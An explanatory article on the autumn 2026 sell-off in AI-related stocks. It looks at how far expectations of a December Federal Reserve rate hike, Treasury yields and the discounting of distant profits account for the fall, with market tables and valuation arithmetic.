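# Interest-rate hike expectations and the November 2026 fall in AI stocks

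## What happened to AI stocks and interest rates in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 shares tied to artificial intelligence fell sharply around the world, after a long rise that took US stock indexes to records. The US market peaked on 6 October and dropped hard on 5 November and again on 20 November. By 2 December it had recovered a little over half of what it had lost by 20 November. During the same weeks investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates at its meeting of 8 and 9 December. Many accounts treat this expectation as a cause of the fall, which may or may not be right.

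"AI stocks" here means shares of companies whose expected profits depend on AI. Chip makers such as Nvidia are the best known, but the group also includes cloud companies, data center builders, and the firms that supply those builders with power and equipment.

### Policy rates, Treasury yields and stock indexes

A policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the US it is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Fed sets a target range for this rate and usually moves the range by a quarter of a percentage point, or 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

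A Treasury yield is the annual return on US government debt bought at today's price. Traders set it by buying and selling, and it moves in the opposite direction to the price. For example, suppose a bond pays $5 a year for ten years and then repays $100. A buyer who pays $100 for it earns 5% a year. If the price drops to about $97.70, the same payments yield 5.30%, and if it rises to about $101.25, they yield 4.84%. Those are roughly the highest and lowest yields in the table below.

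Yields differ by the length of the loan. The 2-year yield follows expected Fed policy closely, because an investor can either lend for two years or keep lending overnight at whatever rate the Fed sets. The 10-year yield reflects expectations for inflation and growth over a longer period.

A stock index combines many share prices into one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the stocks listed on the Nasdaq exchange, where technology companies dominate. Both indexes weight companies by market value, so the largest companies affect them most.

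A share is a claim on uncertain future profits, and a Treasury bond is the safe alternative, so the more the bond pays, the less investors will pay for the same profits. Higher rates also raise the cost of borrowing, which matters to the AI industry because it builds data centers partly on credit. Over the long term, share prices tend to follow corporate profits and interest rates, according to the news agency AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The link is much weaker over a single day, and a fall in shares can also affect yields. Frightened investors who sell shares often put the money into Treasuries, which pushes bond prices up and yields down. AP suggested this as a possible reason for the drop in yields on 5 November.

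### From the October record to early December

Most of the closing levels below come from AP's report of 5 November, Troise and Veiga's *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (2026), and two reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) and *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The index levels for 4, 19 and 30 November are calculated from the next session's close by removing that session's change.

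The two record levels are estimates. AP put the Nasdaq 11.9% below its high on 5 November, which implies a high of about 27,600. SBI Research measured an 11.6% fall in the S&P 500 over the 33 sessions after its peak, according to Times of Oman's *US market correction gathers pace, outstrips early dot-com crash decline* (2026). The 33rd session was 20 November, and that day's close implies a record of about 7,817. A dash marks a figure missing from the news reports used for the table.

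| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | 10-year yield | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct | about 7,817 | about 27,600 | — | Both indexes set records |
| Oct, day not given | — | — | above 5.30% | Peak in the yield |
| 3 Nov | — | — | 4.95% | US midterm elections |
| 4 Nov | 7,688.62 | 25,736.52 | 4.90% | Post-election rally; oil falls nearly 9% |
| 5 Nov | 7,353.73 (−4.4%) | 24,315.00 (−5.5%) | 4.84% | AI stocks plunge on fear of limits to data-center building |
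| 6 Nov | about 7,376 (+0.3%) | — | — | Small US rebound; heavy losses in Japan and South Korea |
| 9 Nov | — | — | — | US stocks rebound |
| 10 Nov | — | — | — | US inflation report |
| 19 Nov | 7,175.83 (−2.0%) | 23,879.20 (−2.3%) | 5.04% | Anthropic's first day of trading; S&P 500 falls for a sixth day |
| 20 Nov | 6,910.39 (−3.7%) | 22,617.73 (−5.3%) | 4.93% | Seventh day of losses; Nvidia falls 13.8% |
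| 25 Nov | — | — | — | Proposed US tariffs and high inflation data; stocks recover part of a steep morning fall |
| 30 Nov | 7,344.73 | 24,479.21 | — | AI stocks recovering |
| 1 Dec | 7,404.20 (+0.8%) | 24,800.05 (+1.3%) | 5.06% | AI recovery continues |
| 2 Dec | 7,401.26 (−0.04%) | 24,689.01 (−0.5%) | 5.08% | Investors move from technology into health care |

The yield for 6 October, the day stocks peaked, is missing. AP dated the yield's peak above 5.30% only to "last month", meaning October, and gave no figure for 6 October. These numbers therefore don't show whether yields were still rising when share prices turned, or how much they changed between the stock record and the November falls. The first day with a firm figure in all three columns is 4 November. Any comparison that starts on 6 October needs that day's yield from another source, and the October high can't be used in its place.

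Technology shares had already fallen sharply on some days in mid-October. On 12 October they sold off in New York after a Houthi attack on a Saudi airport pushed up oil prices, and Taiwan's main index, the Taiex, lost nearly 961 points the next day, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex plunges 960 points as tech stocks hit by heavy U.S. losses* (2026). Two days later it lost more than 1,600 points, its sixth-largest one-day points loss. This time dealers blamed fears that the Fed would raise interest rates after US inflation data came in above expectations, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers 6th steepest daily point loss led by tech stocks* (2026).

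On 4 November, the day after the elections, Amazon, Meta and Google rose because investors thought new restrictions on data centers would force the companies to spend less and keep more cash. Investors reversed the trade within a day, according to a CNN account carried in Times of Oman's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026). On 5 November the S&P 500 had its worst session since April 2025, when President Trump announced the "Liberation Day" tariffs. The Nasdaq closed in a correction, a fall of more than 10% from a recent high.

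The selling then paused, and the Nasdaq closed on 13 November at about 25,100, some 3% above its 5 November close. That figure is estimated from the index's 10% loss over the following week. The S&P 500 had already started falling on 12 November, and its losing streak lasted until 20 November, the longest since the start of the pandemic in 2020.

Most of the losses came at the end of that streak. The S&P 500 entered a correction on 20 November, and the Nasdaq fell below its level at the start of the year. Reuters' *Nasdaq plunges 5% a day after Anthropic debut* (2026) called the Nasdaq's weekly loss the biggest since 2020. The VIX, which measures how much options traders expect the S&P 500 to move, jumped 33% to 37 that day. SBI Research found that the decline since the record was sharper than the opening phase of the dot-com crash, though a comparison of speed is weak evidence of how far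 prices would fall.

AI stocks sold off heavily again on 24 November, according to ABC News' *Global stocks are mixed as AI shares tumble* (2026). At midday the next day, AP's *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026) reported a deepening AI sell-off and new data showing high inflation. But buyers came in during the afternoon, before the Thanksgiving holiday, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average finished higher. AsiaOne's *World stocks tumble as Trump tariffs rattle markets, AI rally fades* (2026) also linked that day's retreat to the Trump administration's proposal for new tariffs on 14 trading partners.

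By 2 December the S&P 500 had risen 7.1% from its 20 November close, and the Nasdaq had risen 9.2%. The S&P 500 was still about 5% below its record, and the Nasdaq was more than 10% below its peak. The 10-year yield was 5.08%, higher than on either of the two worst days for stocks.

### Which shares and countries fell most

Among the large companies, chip makers fell the most. On 5 November Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) fell 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3%. Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026) ranked it as the worst day for US chip shares in six years. On 20 November AMD fell another 13.3%, Micron fell 13.9% and Broadcom 12.1%, and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks the industry, dropped 10.7%. Nvidia also fell that day, for the ninth time in ten sessions. By then it also faced a scandal around its co-founder Jensen Huang and a report that US regulators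 were examining its accounts.

Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowed money, did even worse over the whole period. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Midway through trading on 5 November, Nebius was down 15%, and the data-center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN were each down more than 14%. Some prices improved later in the session. CoreWeave, for example, was down 12% when Reuters filed its story and closed 9.8% lower.

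Shares in companies that make neither chips nor software also fell. GE Vernova, whose equipment helps to power data centers, fell 7.5% on 5 November. On 20 November, Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells, fell 15.3%, and Corning, which makes optical products, fell 10.9%. Some of these shares later rose just as sharply. Bloom gained more than 18% on 1 December, after reports that SpaceX would use its fuel cells at a Texas data center.

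Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, fell much less. Amazon was down 2.5% during trading on 5 November, and Alphabet and Microsoft were down about 2%. These companies fund much of their building from their own profits, and the rally of 4 November showed that some investors thought a slower build-out might even help them.

Asian markets fell at least as sharply. South Korea's Kospi index lost 5.3% on 5 November. The next morning it fell more than 8%, which triggered a 20-minute trading halt, according to AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026). The Kospi closed 6% lower and Japan's Nikkei 225 fell about 6%, while the memory-chip makers SK hynix and Samsung Electronics lost 10.4% and 6.4%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off*. On 20 November the Nikkei and the Kospi each lost more than 5%.

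Shares in Taiwan, home of the chip manufacturer TSMC, fell the most. During trading on 20 November they were down 16% for the week, the biggest weekly decline since 1991, according to AsiaOne's *Asian shares head for worst week since 2020 as AI rout deepens* (2026). European shares fell much less. The Stoxx 600, a broad European index, lost about 1% on 6 November.

### Why a few companies can move a whole index

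Weighting by market value makes an index very sensitive to its largest members. If a company makes up 7% of an index and its shares fall 10%, the index loses 0.7% even if no other share moves. If a company that makes up 0.05% of the index went bankrupt, the index would lose only 0.05%. After years of enormous gains, Nvidia and several other AI companies are among the largest in the S&P 500, and AP noted that a 1% move in Nvidia affects the index more than a 1% move in nearly any other US stock.

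On 20 November, most stocks outside technology rose, according to Troise and Veiga. The cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7%, and the homebuilder Lennar gained 1%. The S&P 500 still lost 3.7%, while the Dow, which has less exposure to technology, fell only 1.9%.

The losses on 5 November were more widespread. Most US stocks had been rising that morning, but they lost those gains, and the Dow ended 3.4% lower. The S&P 500's two big November falls were similar in size, but the first pulled down much of the market, while AI stocks and other technology shares accounted for most of the second.

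Korea's Kospi index is even more concentrated. Samsung and SK hynix make up so much of it that a fall in memory-chip stocks almost inevitably pulls it down.

### The loss of nearly $9 trillion, and other totals

On 21 November, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported a loss of nearly $9 trillion in *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026), alongside the news that US stocks had just had their worst week in more than 18 months. A reader could easily mistake the figure for that week's loss.

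The figure came from Reuters and covers about three months. *Crni dani na svjetskim burzama* (2026), in the Croatian business daily Poslovni dnevnik, credits Reuters and describes the figure as the market value that shares worldwide had lost since a peak in August. The period ended no later than 11:15 a.m. New York time on 20 November, when the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje published *Šta se dešava sa svjetskim berzama?* (2026), which gave the same figure but misprinted it as billions. The S&P 500 had opened only about 0.5% lower that day, so the figure leaves out most of the 3.7% fall that followed.

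The $9 trillion is therefore the loss across all industries worldwide from August to about 19 or 20 November, not just the loss on AI stocks or in November. The world total peaked in August, weeks before the US record, so some of the loss may have come before US stocks began to fall.

*Srušile se burze diljem svijeta* (Kundić, 2026), published in the Croatian daily Novi list on 21 November, gives a conflicting account in its headline, with $8.7 trillion lost in a single week. This may be the Reuters figure with the wrong dates. It could also be a separate calculation that includes all of 20 November, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that they come from the same source.

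The prediction-market company Kalshi posted another total, a $7.5 trillion loss for US stocks in their "worst streak since COVID-19". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stock Market Loses $7.5 Trillion in Worst Streak Since COVID-19* (2026) repeated the figure without a method or dates. It looks too large for seven sessions. The S&P 500 fell 335 points on 5 November, and the two main estimates of that day's loss, $2.5 trillion and $3.2 trillion, give two rates of loss per point. To lose $7.5 trillion, the index would have had to start the streak near 7,700 at the higher rate, about where it stood after the post-election rally, or above its record at the lower rate, which is impossible. At the same rates, the whole fall from 6 October to 20 November comes to between $6.8 trillion and $8.7 trillion, so Kalshi's figure fits that longer period better.

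The estimates for 5 November cover only that day and only the US. CNN put the loss at $2.5 trillion, according to the Times of Oman, and the Financial Times put it at $3.2 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Reuters, writing before the close, reported that the Nasdaq 100 alone was on course to lose more than $2 trillion. In Australia, *Greatest loss of wealth in history raises AI doubts* (Patrick, 2026) gave a figure of $3.6 trillion, more than the value of the entire Australian stock exchange. That figure is probably in Australian dollars. At 65 to 70 US cents each, it would be US$2.3 trillion to US$2.5 trillion, close to CNN's estimate. The gap between the CNN and Financial Times estimates remains unexplained, though the two may have counted different sets of companies.

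## Why investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates

Investors expected the Fed to raise rates in December mainly because US inflation was almost twice its 2% goal and the economy was still growing fast. The Fed had already raised its policy rate in September and had come close to doing so again in October. By 18 November, futures prices implied a nearly 95% chance of a December increase.

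### Inflation, the Iran war and the September increase

Monthly inflation swung widely during 2026. The consumer price index (CPI), the best-known measure of US inflation, rose 0.87% in March, fell 0.42% in June and rose 0.65% in September (Brown, 2026, *Price pressures persisted in October*). For comparison, inflation of 2% a year is about 0.17% a month.

Energy prices account for much of the swing. The war with Iran drove US gasoline above $4 a gallon (Wiseman 2026, *US employers added a surprising 165,000 jobs in October*). A jump in oil prices raises annual inflation for only about a year, so a central bank can choose to wait for the effect to pass. The Fed did so in July, keeping its target range at 3.50% to 3.75% and attributing part of the inflation to supply shocks in energy and other sectors. Three of the twelve voters, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, already wanted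 an increase.

By September the committee had dropped that explanation. *美联储再次发布“最简声明”，全文对比美联储9月会议声明* (鲍, 2026), a comparison of the July and September statements for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, found no mention of supply shocks in the September statement. All twelve voters backed raising rates to a range of 3.75% to 4.00%, the Fed's first increase in three years.

Fed chairman Kevin Warsh explained the decision at his press conference on 16 September (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The Fed had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving toward its goal "clearly and at sufficient speed", and the summer's data didn't meet that standard. The Fed defines its goal using the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers a wider range of spending than the CPI. By that measure, prices had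 risen about 3.6% in the 12 months to August, or 3.2% without food and energy. The CPI without food and energy had risen only 2.4%, so anyone who followed only the CPI might have thought the Fed was overreacting.

Even after the increase, the policy rate was about 3.9%, barely above inflation of 3.6%. That left a real interest rate of roughly 0.3%. Strictly, the real rate should be calculated with expected inflation, which was lower, so it would be somewhat higher. Warsh said he would be "hard-pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive.

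The other officials also published forecasts that day, with a median policy rate of 4.1% at the end of 2026 and through 2027. The new range had a midpoint of 3.875%, and a quarter-point increase would raise that to 4.125%. The median forecast therefore implied one more increase in 2026, at either the October or December meeting, and none in 2027.

Long-term yields kept climbing after the meeting. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026) reported that the 10-year yield reached 5.11% on 23 September, its 2007 level, after a survey of US businesses found activity and costs rising at their fastest pace in years. The yield topped 5.30% in early October, according to an AP story published by WGAU, *US stocks fall after a discouraging update on inflation* (2026). Yields therefore peaked at about the same time as US stocks, which set their record on 6 October.

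### The October decision to wait

On 28 October the Fed voted ten to two to leave its range unchanged. In its statement, reproduced in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), the committee upgraded its description of growth from "solid" to "strong". The only reason it gave for waiting was that it needed more information. Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, again voted for an increase, this time joined by Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. Kashkari and Logan accepted the delay.

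Warsh described an economy that needed little help. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for 28 October, he said consumer spending was probably growing at more than 3% a year and business investment at about a double-digit pace. Energy prices had also risen again. However, borrowing conditions had tightened for some businesses and households since September, although Warsh was still unwilling to call them tight overall.

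Officials regarded the October decision as "a close call", according to minutes released on 18 November (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). News reports differ on what the minutes implied for December. According to an AP report published by ABC News, *Fed minutes* (2026), nearly all officials expected a quarter-point increase at that meeting. According to Xinhua's report, *会议纪要显示美联储官员倾向进一步加息* (刘, 2026), nearly all thought further increases might be appropriate "in the coming months", which would also fit a first move in January. Xinhua's version sounds more like the usual language of Fed minutes. Both reports agree that some officials were open to a larger increase.

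Warsh kept his statements short and gave no forecast of his own for the policy rate, so investors had to infer the December decision from economic data and other officials' speeches.

Other central banks were also raising rates. The European Central Bank did so in September, citing inflation from the Middle East conflict, and the Bank of England followed on 5 November, the day US stocks had their first big fall. In late July, the yen was so weak that the Japanese and US governments intervened together to support it. A weak yen makes Japan's imports more expensive, which strengthens the case for higher rates there too.

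### AI building as a cause of higher rates

Some of the upward pressure on interest rates came from AI companies' own spending.

Rising goods prices were one reason to expect a rate increase. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September report that inflation in August was higher than a year earlier. Fed staff attributed this mostly to past tariff increases, higher energy and input costs, and higher prices for technology products, which they linked to AI building. They didn't estimate how much each cause contributed. Data centers need some of the same components as phones and laptops, especially memory chips, so building many data centers quickly can make ordinary electronics more expensive.

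Electricity is the other obvious candidate. Its price rose 0.9% in October, faster than energy prices as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026). But a single month's figure is weak evidence because it can't separate the effect of data center demand from that of fuel costs.

Investment in AI also adds to total spending. Warsh said that capital expenditure was a historically high share of the economy, led by high-tech investment. Both that investment and consumer spending helped US output grow at a 3.4% annual rate from July to September. If spending grows faster than the economy's capacity to produce, prices rise and a central bank has reason to raise rates. However, much of the AI equipment is imported, and spending on imports puts less strain on American factories and workers.

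The evidence for a labor shortage is weak. Average hourly pay rose 3.1% in the year to October and trailed inflation for the seventh month in a row, as Wiseman reported. Data-center builders may well be bidding up electricians' wages, but a shortage confined to a few trades would barely affect national pay figures.

Borrowing by AI companies can raise long-term yields even if the Fed does nothing. Companies that sell large amounts of long-term debt compete with the US government for the same lenders, who can then demand a higher term premium, the extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The manager of the Fed's market operations told the September meeting that market commentators had cited this as one reason for higher yields. The manager also listed geopolitical events and uncertainty over a Treasury program to buy back its own bonds.

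That briefing puts a rough upper limit on how much AI borrowing raised Treasury yields. Yields on 2- to 10-year Treasuries rose by about 35 basis points between the July and September meetings. Higher expected policy rates and strong economic data caused part of the rise, and AI borrowing was one of at least three causes of the rest. AI borrowing can therefore explain only a fraction of the 35 basis points, although it may also have pushed up yields earlier in the year.

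In October, the great majority of Fed officials said high energy prices were contributing to inflation, while a smaller group called the AI buildout an important source of inflation risk, according to 刘.

Some officials at the same meeting argued the opposite, saying that if AI lets each worker produce more, companies can expand output without tightening the job market. Others worried that companies were investing too much in AI, which would lead to disappointing returns and crowd out other investment.

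The two sides are partly considering different periods. A data center needs chips, power and builders before it opens, while any gain in productivity comes later, as businesses learn to use what it provides. In both September and October, Warsh described productivity growth as strong but inflation as too high, so whatever AI had contributed by then hadn't been enough to control inflation. Higher productivity also doesn't necessarily lower interest rates, because companies that expect better returns want to borrow and invest more, which tends to raise real rates even as inflation falls.

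Preston Caldwell of Morningstar argued in late October that either mass layoffs or a slowdown in AI spending would probably require large rate cuts.

### How futures prices become hike odds

The odds of a rate hike come from the prices of fed funds futures, contracts that let traders bet on the average federal funds rate in a given month. A contract's final price is 100 minus that average, so a price of 96.00 implies a rate of 4.00%. CME Group, the exchange company that runs this market, uses a tool called FedWatch to convert the prices into probabilities, which most news reports quote.

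Suppose the federal funds rate is 3.88% before the December meeting. There was no Fed meeting in November, so the November contract gives a good estimate of this rate. A decision on 9 December takes effect the next day, so the old rate applies for 9 days of the month and the new one for 22.

If the Fed leaves rates unchanged, the December average will be 3.88% and the contract should end at 96.12. A quarter-point increase would raise the average by 25 × 22/31, or about 17.7 basis points. If the contract trades at 95.98, the implied average is 4.02%, 14 basis points above the starting rate. Dividing 14 by 17.7 gives a 79% probability of an increase.

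A change of just one basis point in the December contract moves the odds by almost six percentage points. The method also assumes that the price reflects only what traders expect, but some may pay a little extra to protect themselves against a rate increase.

FedWatch's probabilities become harder to interpret once traders start to consider a half-point increase. The futures price reflects only the average size of the expected move, and many combinations of odds can produce the same average. On 10 November FedWatch showed a 90% chance of a quarter-point increase and a 10% chance of a half-point increase, which averages 27.5 basis points. A 5% chance of no change, an 80% chance of a quarter point and a 15% chance of a half point gives the same average. FedWatch splits the probability between the two multiples of a quarter point nearest the average, so its figures for that day don't mean that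 traders had ruled out a pause.

### Hike odds from 5 to 18 November

The 2-year yields for 4 and 9 November are calculated by subtracting the next session's change from that session's yield. The yields come from two sources, whose figures could differ by a few basis points.

| Date | Odds of a December increase | 2-year yield | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Nov | — | about 4.58% | Day after the midterm elections |
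| 5 Nov | about 67% | 4.46% | AI stocks plunge |
| 6 Nov | 77% | — | October jobs report |
| 9 Nov | 82% | about 4.55% | US stocks rebound |
| 10 Nov | 90% for a quarter point, 10% for a half point | 4.74% | October inflation report |
| 18 Nov | nearly 95% | — | Minutes of the October meeting |

The 2-year Treasury yield seems to have fallen 12 basis points to 4.46% on 5 November, the day AI stocks plunged and before the jobs report came out. The figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026), whose headline is probably wrong about the cause. The site took the yield from FRED, a public database that usually runs a day behind the market, and a companion item put the 10-year yield at 4.84%, which was AP's closing figure for 5 November.

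The October jobs report was much stronger than economists had forecast. Employers added 165,000 jobs, against an expected 65,000, and the Labor Department added 84,000 to its earlier counts for August and September. Unemployment dipped to 4.1% even though 421,000 people joined the labor force. The odds of a December rate increase rose by about 10 percentage points in a day. *Why the AI Selloff Got It Wrong* (Remsburg, 2026) reports that they had reached 82% by the following Monday.

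The strong hiring report mostly removed a reason for the Fed not to raise rates, because officials had less cause to fear that higher rates would tip a weak job market into recession. It didn't prove that inflation would get worse. Pay was still rising more slowly than prices, so there was little sign that wages were driving inflation.

The inflation report of 10 November moved bonds much more. Consumer prices rose 0.4% in October, against a forecast of 0.3%, and core prices, which exclude food and energy, rose 0.3%, against a forecast of 0.2% (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). Over a full year, the expected core rate would compound to 2.4% and the reported rate to 3.7%. Investors also had no 12-month rate for context, because the 2025 government shutdown had interrupted data collection and there was no October 2025 index to compare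 with.

In London that morning, before the release, Fed governor Christopher Waller said that the Fed should consider a half-point increase if core prices had risen 0.3%, and that a smaller move could put its credibility at risk. Core prices had risen exactly 0.3%. The 2-year yield jumped 18.9 basis points to 4.736%, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Drop as Rate-Hike Worries Rise*, and stocks fell modestly. Oil prices also fell that day. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was at about $92 a barrel, down from more than $112 at the start of the month, so energy prices don't easily explain the rise in yields.

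Over the following week, several officials argued for more increases. Hammack, who had voted for an increase in both July and October, called for restrictive policy, meaning rates high enough to slow the economy. On 18 November Waller told CNBC that inflation was spreading to more goods and services and repeated his case for a half-point increase. He noted that core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over three months and that businesses seemed increasingly willing to pass on their costs. The minutes of the October meeting came out the same day. Only one other official seemed to share Waller's interest in a half-point increase in December, and it isn't clear that this official had a vote.

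The quoted probabilities rose from 77% to 82%, 90% and then nearly 95%, but on 18 November traders expected a slightly smaller increase from the December meeting than they had eight days earlier, despite Waller's efforts. The figures for 10 November already added up to certainty of some increase, with an average expected move of 27.5 basis points. If the "nearly 95%" of 18 November referred to a quarter-point increase, with a small chance of a half point, the average was about 26 basis points. If the remainder was a chance of no change, it was about 24.

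### Rates beyond the December meeting

The 2-year Treasury yield is a better measure of the rate outlook than the odds of an increase at one meeting. It is roughly the average policy rate investors expect over the next two years, plus a small term premium. A single quarter-point increase makes little difference to a two-year loan, and investors care far more about how many increases will follow.

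On 10 November, the average increase investors expected in December rose from 20.5 basis points, based on the previous day's odds of 82%, to 27.5. If investors had changed their minds only about that meeting, the 2-year yield should have risen by about 7 basis points. It rose by almost 19, so the other 12 must have come mostly from higher expected rates in 2027 and 2028.

The level of the yield also suggests that investors expected rate increases. If the Fed had followed its officials' September forecast of one increase in December and none in 2027, the policy rate would have averaged about 4.1% over two years, far below the 4.74% yield. An average of about 4.7% would require roughly four quarter-point increases by June 2027 and no cuts afterwards. Many economists forecast only two increases, according to ABC News, though Waller said that several more might be necessary. So investors either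 expected higher rates than those economists did or required extra yield to compensate for the risk of higher rates.

The 10-year yield is made up of the average real policy rate investors expect over ten years, the inflation they expect, and the term premium. The first two together make up the expected policy rate. The next two years are a fifth of the ten-year average, so if investors expect the policy rate to be half a percentage point higher for two years and then return to its old path, the 10-year yield should rise by only about 10 basis points.

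The same calculation can be applied to 10 November, when the 10-year yield rose 12.6 basis points. The change in the 2-year yield accounts for less than 4 of them. To account for the rest, the rates for years three to ten must have risen by about 11 basis points on average. A single month's inflation report seems a weak reason to revise a forecast for the 2030s, so some of this rise probably came from a higher term premium, although the yields alone can't confirm that.

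Payments on inflation-protected Treasuries rise with consumer prices, so the gap between their yields and those of ordinary Treasuries, called inflation compensation, helps to separate out the inflation component of yields. According to the Federal Reserve, inflation compensation accounted for most of the rise in short-term yields between the July and September meetings. Real rates accounted for most of the rise in longer-term yields, and measures of long-term inflation expectations stayed consistent with the 2% goal. Investors expected high inflation until the Fed eventually brought it under control, and they wanted a higher real return on long bonds.

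## How higher rates lower the value of profits far in the future

A higher interest rate reduces what future money is worth today, and the reduction is larger the later the money arrives. This is the standard reason for expecting AI stocks to fall when rates rise, because their prices depend heavily on profits that investors expect many years from now. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if rates stay higher for a long time. The historical evidence that fast-growing companies do worse than others when rates rise is also surprisingly weak.

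### Present value

Suppose investors want to earn 9% a year on a share. About 5% of that is the safe interest rate, roughly what a 10-year Treasury paid in November 2026, and the other 4% is a risk premium, the extra return they demand for holding something risky. The total is the discount rate. At 9%, $100 due in a year is worth $91.74 today, because $91.74 invested at 9% grows to $100. For $100 due in two years, divide by 1.09 twice, which gives $84.17. In general, a payment C due in n years is worth

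C / (1 + r)ⁿ

where r is the discount rate. The table shows what happens to $100 when r rises from 9% to 9.5%.

| Years until payment | Value at 9% | Value at 9.5% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $91.74 | $91.32 | 0.5% |
| 5 | $64.99 | $63.52 | 2.3% |
| 10 | $42.24 | $40.35 | 4.5% |
| 20 | $17.84 | $16.28 | 8.7% |
| 30 | $7.54 | $6.57 | 12.8% |

A share's value is the sum of the present values of all its future payments. The more of that sum comes from distant years, the more its value falls when interest rates rise.

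Higher rates do less to lower the value of future profits when they come from higher expected inflation. In *Value and Interest Rates*, Maloney and Moskowitz (2020) divide the discount rate into a real safe rate, expected inflation and a risk premium. If expected inflation rises by a percentage point and a company can raise its prices to match, its future profits in dollars also grow a percentage point faster, and the two effects roughly cancel. A rise in real rates has no such offset. The rise in longer-term yields between July and September came mostly from real rates, so most of it lowered the value of future profits.

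### Profits that grow at a steady rate

Adding up payments for every future year sounds laborious, but there is a shortcut if profits grow at a constant rate g. Let D be next year's profit, meaning cash that actually reaches shareholders. The price P is then

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 + g)/(1 + r) turns every term on the right into the one after it. The result is the original sum without its first term:

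P × (1 + g)/(1 + r) = P − D/(1 + r)

Multiplying through by 1 + r and collecting the terms in P leaves

P = D / (r − g)

The formula only works if g is smaller than r. Otherwise the terms never shrink and the sum is infinite.

At a discount rate of 9%, a company growing at 3% is worth 1/0.06, or 16.7 times next year's profit. A company growing at 6% is worth 33.3 times. If the discount rate rises to 9.5%, the multiples drop to 15.4 and 28.6. The slower company loses 7.7% of its value and the faster one loses 14.3%, even though neither company's expected profits have changed.

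A share's equity duration is the percentage of its value lost for each percentage point of lasting increase in the discount rate. In this formula it equals 1/(r − g), so the two companies have durations of 16.7 and 33.3. Those figures are exact only for very small changes. A full one-point increase would reduce the value of the companies' shares by 14.3% and 25%, because each further increase removes a smaller percentage of the remaining value.

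The 6% company is unrealistic. If the economy grows at 4% a year in dollars, a company growing at 6% for ever would eventually earn more than the whole economy produces. This affects the valuation because half of the company's value comes from profits more than 25 years away, compared with about a quarter for the company growing at 3%.

A two-stage valuation avoids the problem by letting growth slow down. Suppose a company's profits grow 13% a year until year ten and 3% a year after that. At a 9% discount rate, it is worth about 33 times next year's profit, nearly the same multiple as the company that grows at 6% forever. When the discount rate rises to 9.5%, it loses only 8.8% of its value, because more of its profits arrive in the first two decades. A share with a high price relative to profits is therefore not necessarily unusually sensitive to interest rates.

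### Temporary and lasting increases

All of these examples assume that the discount rate rises permanently. Fed increases usually don't last, since the Fed raises its rate to slow inflation and often cuts it again later.

Suppose investors expect the discount rate to be a quarter of a percentage point higher for two years and then return to 9%. Any dollar due after those two years loses the same share of its present value, 1 − (1.09/1.0925)², or just under 0.5%. This is true whether it is due in year three or year thirty, because the higher rate applies for only two years in either case.

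| How long a quarter-point increase lasts | Loss for a company growing at 3% | Loss for a company growing at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.44% | 0.45% |
| Ten years | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| For ever | 4.0% | 7.7% |

Even if the rate increase lasts ten years, the faster-growing company loses only slightly more value than the slower-growing one. Nearly all of the extra sensitivity of long-duration stocks comes from changes in rates beyond year ten.

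The 2-year Treasury yield in November was consistent with about four quarter-point increases. If the discount rate were one percentage point higher for two years and then returned to its old level, the present value of every later profit would fall by 1.8%. That loss would be noticeable, but almost the same for companies with distant profits as for other companies.

The odds of a December increase are therefore a poor guide to how far rates could lower AI stock prices through discounting. Long-term real yields are a better guide. The 10-year yield covers only the first decade, so the 30-year yield would be more useful for a company that expects most of its profits in the 2040s.

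### Measuring equity duration

A bond's duration is easy to calculate because its payments are fixed. It is the average wait for those payments in years, with each wait weighted by the payment's share of the bond's present value. Dividing the duration by 1 + r gives the percentage loss for a one-point rise in the yield. The 10-year bond in the first section lost 2.3% when its yield rose by 0.3 points, so its duration by this measure is a little under 8.

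A share has no fixed payments and no final date, so *Implied Equity Duration* (Dechow, Sloan and Soliman, 2004) uses a company's accounts to forecast its payments for ten years. The forecast starts from the company's latest return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital) and sales growth, and assumes that both move gradually back toward long-run averages of 12% and 6%, respectively. The paper treats the part of the share price that these ten years don't explain as the value of a level stream of payments that starts in year eleven and never ends.

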